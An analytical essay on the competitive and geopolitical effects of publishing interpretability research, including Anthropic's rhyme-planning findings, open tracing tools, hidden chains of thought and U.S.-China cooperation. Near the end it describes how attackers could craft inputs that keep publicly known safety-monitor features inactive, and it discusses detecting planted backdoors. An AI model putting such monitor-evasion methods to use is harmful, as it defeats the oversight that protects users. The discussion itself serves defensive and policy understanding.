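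Models with similar scores can work differently. Gemma-3-27B stores its planned rhyme at the line break, but the larger Llama-3.1-70B doesn't. A rival can study an open model of equal strength to learn what capable models commonly do, but still needs Anthropic's paper to learn what Claude does.

A system card avoids nearly all of the delay. For Opus 5, Anthropic analysed internal states from a snapshot saved during training, and the released model was trained further. That training could have weakened or strengthened the habit of thinking about graders. A rival can settle this by testing the released model, using the card as a fresh hint about where to look, and can have an answer the same day.

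### Whether a mechanism outlives its model

None of this delay would matter if newer models kept the mechanisms of older ones. A paper on Sonnet 4.5 would then be nearly as good as a paper on whatever Anthropic sells today. How far that holds depends on two rates, the chance that a successor keeps a property and the chance that a successor gains it when the older model lacked it. After n new models,

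remaining effect = original effect × (chance of keeping − chance of gaining)ⁿ

where the effect is the change that the finding made to the rival's belief, in percentage points. Suppose a rival began at 50% and a finding raised its belief to 89%, as in the earlier example of the special training technique. In the table, a general mechanism has a 90% chance of surviving each new release, and a specific weakness has a 50% chance, because developers try to fix weaknesses. Either has a 10% chance of appearing in a model whose predecessor lacked it.

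| New models since the study | Mechanism: belief with the finding / without | Weakness: belief with the finding / without |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% / 50% | 89% / 50% |
| 1 | 81% / 50% | 46% / 30% |
| 2 | 75% / 50% | 28% / 22% |
| 3 | 70% / 50% | 21% / 19% |

*All figures are invented for illustration.*

After three releases, the finding about the mechanism still changes the rival's estimate by 20 points, and the finding about the weakness changes it by about two.

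There is decent evidence that general mechanisms carry over to newer models. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Sonnet 4.5 both plan rhymes in advance, work through unstated intermediate steps, and represent English words internally when given a question in Chinese. The two teams used different tools, so nobody has shown that the circuits are the same, but the models respond similarly to interventions. The J-space is also present before fine-tuning, so a developer would probably have to change pre-training to remove it.

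Mechanisms of this kind survive because ordinary training produces them, but it produces them in other companies' models as well, which limits what a rival can learn from them. Anthropic released code for the lens with the paper, and Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), links to a demonstration on open-weight models. Hugging Face, which hosts many of those models, reproduces a small example on an open one in *J-Space*, its explanation of the method. If most models have the same structure, the belief never rises to 89%, and it doesn't matter that the finding ages slowly. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know how the J-space changes with a model's size. If it turned out to be much richer in stronger models, a rival would learn more from its presence in a new one.

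Weaknesses are more revealing, and some last longer than the 50% in the table suggests. Inventing facts, for instance, has persisted from Claude 3.5 Haiku to Opus 5, released 21 months later. A question that exposes this weakness may stop working sooner, because a newer model can know the right answer. A rival that wrote its tests around Andrej Karpathy's papers might conclude that Anthropic had solved the problem, so it should write new questions for every release.

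## What rivals have done with published findings, and the dispute over sharing them

The finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes prompted a lot of follow-up work, much of it public. Other researchers could have taken three things from the March 2025 study: facts about Haiku, a method for finding such facts, or clues about how to build a better model. These differ greatly in value to a competitor, but arguments about publishing interpretability research (the study of how models work internally) often fail to distinguish between them.

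### How the rhyming result spread

The method reached other laboratories through free software. Anthropic released a public tracing library two months after the Haiku study and credits it to Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, two researchers in its fellowship programme. Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, from the Haiku team, mentored them. Decode Research connected the library to Neuronpedia, a website where people can draw and explore graphs. The Gemma graphs there used transcoders from GemmaScope, a Google DeepMind project, so outsiders could try Anthropic's method partly because a competitor had released its own tools for free.

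Hanna and colleagues tested the library on models with up to 14 billion parameters, and other teams soon extended the method. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* applies it to a Gemma model that also processes images. *CLT-Forge* (2026) describes an open library for training cross-layer transcoders, the step that took the most computing in the Haiku study. Its funders include Germany's research ministry and several philanthropic foundations. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) describes a platform that edits facts stored in a model to find where an attribution graph represents them. The platform includes a modified copy of Anthropic's program for displaying its graphs, which Anthropic's licence lets anyone reuse.

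Two teams studied rhyme in models of several sizes. Callum McDougall and Neel Nanda, two of Maar's three co-authors on *What's the Plan?*, work at Google DeepMind. The team adopted the question and the distinction between forward and backward planning, but replaced the transcoder with a test that needs much less computation. They said they did this because nobody outside Anthropic could reproduce the finding about Claude, since the model is private and the method complex. Hanna and Ameisen kept the transcoders and looked for planning in Alibaba's Qwen-3. Hanna did this work in Anthropic's fellowship programme, so Anthropic was helping to study a competitor's model.

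| Work | Date | Model studied | Taken from Anthropic's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and colleagues | 2025 | Gemma-2 2B and others | Tracing method, Dallas question |
| Maar and colleagues | January 2026 | 23 models from Google, Meta and Alibaba | The question about rhyme |
| *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* | February 2026 | Gemma-3 4B | Tracing method |
| *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* | April 2026 | Qwen-3, five sizes | Tracing method, the question about rhyme |
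| *Circuit-Diff* | September 2026 | Gemma-2 2B | Tracing code, display program |

The two planning studies treated the finding about Haiku's rhymes as a hypothesis to test in other models. None of the work described here uses a fact about Haiku to improve another model.

Hanna and Ameisen could change Qwen-3's features to investigate puzzling results. Alibaba's researchers could only read the published findings on Haiku's couplets, because Anthropic keeps that model's parameters private.

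### Looking for a change in training or products

No developer is publicly known to have changed how it trains a model, or what it sells, because of a circuit finding about a competitor's model. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because companies rarely explain their training choices. If an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that some developer has made such a change, and a 10% chance that the change would become public, hearing of no case should lower the first estimate only to 47%.

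The Haiku study also doesn't explain how Anthropic trained the model, so it is hard to see what a rival would have copied from it. A rival is more likely to have copied the method in the July 2026 paper on newer Claude models, which fine-tunes a model on its own reflections about honesty. But that paper is only three months old, which is little time for a copy to appear in a released product.

The closest precedent involves induction heads, which Anthropic described in 2022. An induction head is an attention head that looks for an earlier appearance of the current word and copies what came after it. If a story mentions "Inspector Okafor" and later says "Inspector", an induction head pushes the model towards "Okafor". Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, reported that two recent papers on improving models had cited induction heads as a core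 motivation, and that the people who wrote those papers had confirmed this.

So published work on a model's internals has influenced the design of other models at least twice. But induction heads are a general mechanism in language models, so the designers could have learned from any company's model what a good architecture should be able to do. Planned rhymes might be useful in the same way, for example as a test of whether a new architecture can hold a word in reserve for eight tokens. Designers would then be learning about language models in general, and it would hardly matter that the first example came from Anthropic.

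### Whether understanding a model helps to improve it

In a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work, Hobbhahn and Chan asked whether interpretability can advance capabilities (what models can do) faster than it advances alignment (the effort to make models pursue the goals people intend). The case for caution is that a system is easier to improve once people understand it. Better knowledge of biology led to better medicine, and better knowledge of neural networks could likewise lead to more capable models.

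Mckernon (2023), writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, makes the same case in *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, based on ideas from Justin Shovelain. His main example is Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained using a pattern it had found in how model size and the amount of training text should grow together. Chinchilla beat larger competitors. The example supports his general point that understanding leads to better models, but it is a poor example of interpretability because DeepMind found the pattern by training many models of different sizes and comparing their errors, which required no knowledge of what happened inside them.

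Mckernon also thinks research into an AI's values is much safer than research into its plans, because developers could use knowledge of its plans to make it plan better. By this rule, the rhyming study is the riskier kind. Hanna and Ameisen showed a small version of the effect when they multiplied the activity of planning features and got models to write "an" correctly where the models had failed before. But this only corrected an article in short test sentences, which is much simpler than planning a research project.

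Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, has made the best-known argument for holding some interpretability research back. Mckernon quotes his prediction that if the field succeeds enough to matter for safety, it will first lead to serious improvements in capabilities. Soares told Hobbhahn and Chan that he would ideally like a large interpretability community that shares freely among its members, keeps its findings from everyone else and promises not to use them to build stronger models. In 2023 he thought the field was probably not close to insights that would improve capabilities this much, and he accepted that secrecy would slow its growth.

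The track record supports him on that last point. Hobbhahn and Chan found that interpretability had led to very few capability gains, and that most progress in AI came from high-level insights combined with trial and error. They also explain why this may change. If interpretability is useful for safety roughly in proportion to how useful it is for capabilities, the lack of capability gains may only mean that the field isn't yet good at either.

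They add that a few publications probably account for most of the effect, so a run of harmless ones proves little. Suppose one publication in fifty gives developers a big advantage. There would then be about a 90% chance that none in a group of five would. The Haiku study has had about five follow-ups, too few to prove that circuit studies are safe to publish.

Another contributor to the post, who signs as Lucius, thinks alignment requires enough understanding for researchers to write by hand, in ordinary code, a program about as good as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. He expects that people who could do this would also find ways to build much stronger models. Published circuit studies are very far from that level of understanding, since each graph explains one prompt.

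Less ambitious research can still improve models. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts credits the long study of attention mechanisms, including "attention sinks" (tokens that attract a lot of attention for no obvious reason), with many fundamental improvements. Much of this work mixed informal analysis with intuition and experiments, unlike the structured tracing in the Haiku study. Potts wants researchers to look for methods that lead clearly from analysis to improvement, which suggests he thinks much current interpretability work lacks them.

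This evidence makes it plausible that published interpretability research will help developers build better models, but it gives little reason to think that the findings about Haiku's rhymes have already done so.

### What secrecy costs

Nanda, who later co-wrote *What's the Plan?*, gave one of the more impatient replies in Hobbhahn and Chan's post. He wanted interpretability to be a large and thriving field, and thought people new to it worried far too much about accidentally speeding up AI. He argued that if publishing a result would do harm, the researcher should probably have worked on something else. He would still ask whether a result directly helps someone build stronger models without adding to anyone's understanding, and the Haiku study is clearly not such a result.

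Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in the same post that making a model easier to interpret often makes it worse at its task. The Haiku study depends on this trade-off. The replacement model behind its graphs is only a rough copy of Haiku, so no company would sell it.

The most developed argument against secrecy comes from a writer called 1a3orn, whom a commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* quotes at length. 1a3orn argues that interpretability is a set of tools as well as a theory, and that tools improve when thousands of people use them, complain about them and fix small things. 1a3orn thinks people underestimate the harm secrecy does because they imagine interpretability as a theory that one great insight could complete. 1a3orn accepts that openness would probably speed up AI, but would rather have AI progress arrive six months earlier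 in a world where everyone can look inside their models than have the extra six months without the tools.

The record since May 2025 supports 1a3orn's account of how tools improve. One team adapted the tracing method to images, another wrote software for training the transcoders, and *Circuit-Diff* runs on a version of Anthropic's library that Decode Research maintains. Openness also let outside teams correct the impression Anthropic's study could have left, that language models generally plan rhymes at the line break. They found this planning in only two of the open models they tested. None of this work measures how much the tools speed up AI progress, which is the other side of the dispute over sharing.

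Opponents of wide publication say the field can grow without it. In the same discussion, one of them preferred invitation-only workshops and sharing within a single research group, and thought the work on induction heads had probably done harm. This commenter had no good answer when asked how sharing within a trusted circle would work between organisations. Hobbhahn and Chan propose a compromise in which researchers would first send work with high potential for improving models to a few trusted people, and publish the rest widely.

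One commenter thought that publishing norms could change the speed of AI progress by around 10%. Another thought that almost no individual writer accounts for even 0.1% of that speed, but agreed that norms for a whole field could have a substantial effect. They still disagreed about whether such norms would slow interpretability research more than AI progress overall. No one has measured either effect, so the commenters were guessing.

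Published findings could also help attackers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, warns that if a company monitors a model with publicly known features, attackers can write inputs that leave those features inactive. It recommends withholding detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour where the danger warrants it, but rejects restrictions on the research itself. The danger is greater for open-weight models, because someone with the parameters could try thousands of wordings of a harmful request and keep those that barely activate the "harmful request" features. For Haiku, an attacker can read the names of the features but cannot see how active they are.

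### Chains of thought that OpenAI hid

The information a company withholds from rivals is evidence of what it considers valuable. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers, but showed users only a summary of the chain of thought. OpenAI listed competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding the raw text, along with user experience and its wish to monitor the model's unedited reasoning.

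Raw chains of thought are valuable to competitors, who can train their own models on them. If a rival collected the reasoning for 10,000 hard problems at 5,000 tokens each, the 50 million tokens would cost $500 at a hypothetical price of $10 per million. The rival could start fine-tuning the same week without knowing how o1 works. DeepSeek has shown that this method works by training a small Qwen model on reasoning from its own much larger R1. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, is one of those in Jiralerspong and Bricken's comparison.

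The attribution graph of a couplet shows which features influenced the word "rabbit" on one prompt, but a competitor can't train a model on it to get Haiku's abilities. Anthropic's choices are consistent with this difference. It released its tracing code and its findings about Haiku but kept the model's parameters private, which a rival could use at once. Both companies had several motives, so their choices don't prove how much a disclosure is worth. But the text that OpenAI hid would help a rival build a better model much more than anything in the Haiku study would.

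Hiding the text also hinders research, because readers who see only a summary can't check whether a model's written reasoning mentions a hint it used. But in August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-OSS, a set of open-weight models whose raw reasoning anyone can read.

### Interpretability as a national advantage

Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) worry about the secrecy of American AI companies in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, which they wrote as advice for the US government's AI plan. They expect whoever understands AI best to dominate it. They draw a comparison with the drug industry, where the leading companies understand genes and chemistry, and a company that merely bred new species and hoped for the best would get nowhere. They also compare closed AI companies to AOL, which once controlled internet access for millions of Americans but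 lost its position to firms such as Google that made the open web useful.

Their most concrete evidence is about reasoning models. They write that OpenAI's came first and were better, but that researchers who wanted to understand such models had to study DeepSeek's R1 because OpenAI gave them no access. They conclude that this gave Chinese AI the lead in the latest interpretability work for the first time.

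This attention may not be an advantage for DeepSeek. It gains free research and tools that work well on its models, but outside researchers can also publish R1's flaws, where OpenAI can read about them. The argument also reflects the situation in March 2025. Researchers can now study GPT-OSS as well, and much of the follow-up to the Haiku study used Google's Gemma models, although these are small.

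Bau and colleagues want a middle way between closed models and published parameters. Their example is the National Deep Inference Fabric, which lets researchers run their own code on the computers that hold a model. Researchers can observe and change the model's calculations, while the provider keeps the parameters, monitors use and limits how much data anyone can download. A model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. Even if someone found a way to read the parameters out through such a system, copying them would take almost four years under a limit of 100 megabytes a day.

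The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* starts from the same premise. The memo recommends that the government fund interpretability research, sign research agreements with AI companies and prefer interpretable systems when it buys AI. The expected gains come mostly from putting AI to use. If officials can see why a system fails, they can repair it and trust it with military or diplomatic work sooner than an adversary can. Companies have a similar motive. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says opacity holds back the use of AI for assessments that the law requires to be explainable, among other uses.

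But if understanding AI brings dominance, a government could also conclude that it should keep the best findings to itself. Suppose an American laboratory is a year ahead of a foreign one and develops a way to find and fix a model's errors that saves six months of work. Publishing the method would save both laboratories six months and leave the lead at a year, while keeping it secret would extend the lead to eighteen months. Publishing does more for the American lead only if outsiders improve the method faster than the laboratory could alone, and if American companies make better use of the improvements than foreign ones do.

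Bau and colleagues would probably answer that outside involvement is the goal, since they want many new companies working on the problem. The history of Anthropic's library gives them some support. But it also shows that the benefits don't stay in one country. The library's users include researchers in Europe and Canada, and anyone in China can download it too. The memo proposes research agreements about national security weaknesses but doesn't discuss who may read the results. A government that paid for a list of ways its military systems fail would have good reasons not to publish it.

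### Cooperation between rival states

Even rival governments sometimes share safety technology. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without permission. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), this was possible because the devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. A tracing library is similar in one respect, since Anthropic could release it without revealing anything about Claude's parameters.

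Bucknall and colleagues name four risks of working on AI safety with a rival. The work could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. Of the four areas of research they assess, they conclude that verifying claims about AI systems and developing shared protocols are better suited to cooperation than sharing infrastructure or running joint evaluations.

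Their discussion of evaluations is relevant to interpretability, although it is not one of their four areas. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its scores, and some reasoning models now have this instruction built in. A technique for measuring a model's capabilities thus became a way to improve them. The same could happen with an interpretability method if developers used it to find and repair the steps at which a model's reasoning fails.

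Their four risks come out differently for closed and open-weight models.

| Risk | Tracing one side's closed model together | Tracing an open-weight model together |
|---|---|---|
| Advances AI capabilities everywhere | Possible, if the findings show how to improve models | Possible, for the same reason |
| Helps the rival more | Likely, if the model is better than the rival's own | Smaller, since both sides can download the model |
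| Exposes sensitive information | High, since tracing needs the parameters | Low, since the parameters are public |
| Gives the rival a chance to do harm | Stolen parameters, tampered software | Tampered software |

*These judgements apply the four risks of Bucknall and colleagues to work that they did not assess.*

The planning studies already come close to what the right-hand column describes, without any agreement between governments. Researchers in Amsterdam and at Anthropic studied Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and published code and results that Alibaba can use to improve them. This kind of one-sided research on a shared model is easier than a joint project. Joint academic work is also common. American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries, and since 2017 China has been the most frequent foreign partner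 of American researchers on AI safety.

Governments have been more hesitant. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) puts lack of interpretability in its "moderate" group of topics, together with dangerous capabilities and weak cybersecurity. Chinese organisations do share the concern. The AI company SenseTime has written of an "interpretability risk" that comes from people's limited ability to understand algorithms.

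Rivals can agree that models are hard to understand without agreeing to let each other inspect one. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish between verifying a claim and uncovering something new. A circuit study does the second, which makes it harder to control what an inspector learns. The Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries photograph each other's territory from the air, dealt with a similar problem by allowing only certified sensors of a fixed resolution. An interpretability agreement could similarly let inspectors run one agreed test on a closed model and take away only the result, such as whether the test found a hidden backdoor.

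The test would have to find backdoors reliably. In the experiments with planted quirks, older methods of comparing models found only four to six of the ten. If an inspector's test missed backdoors that often, a state with a backdoor in place could pass the inspection about half the time.
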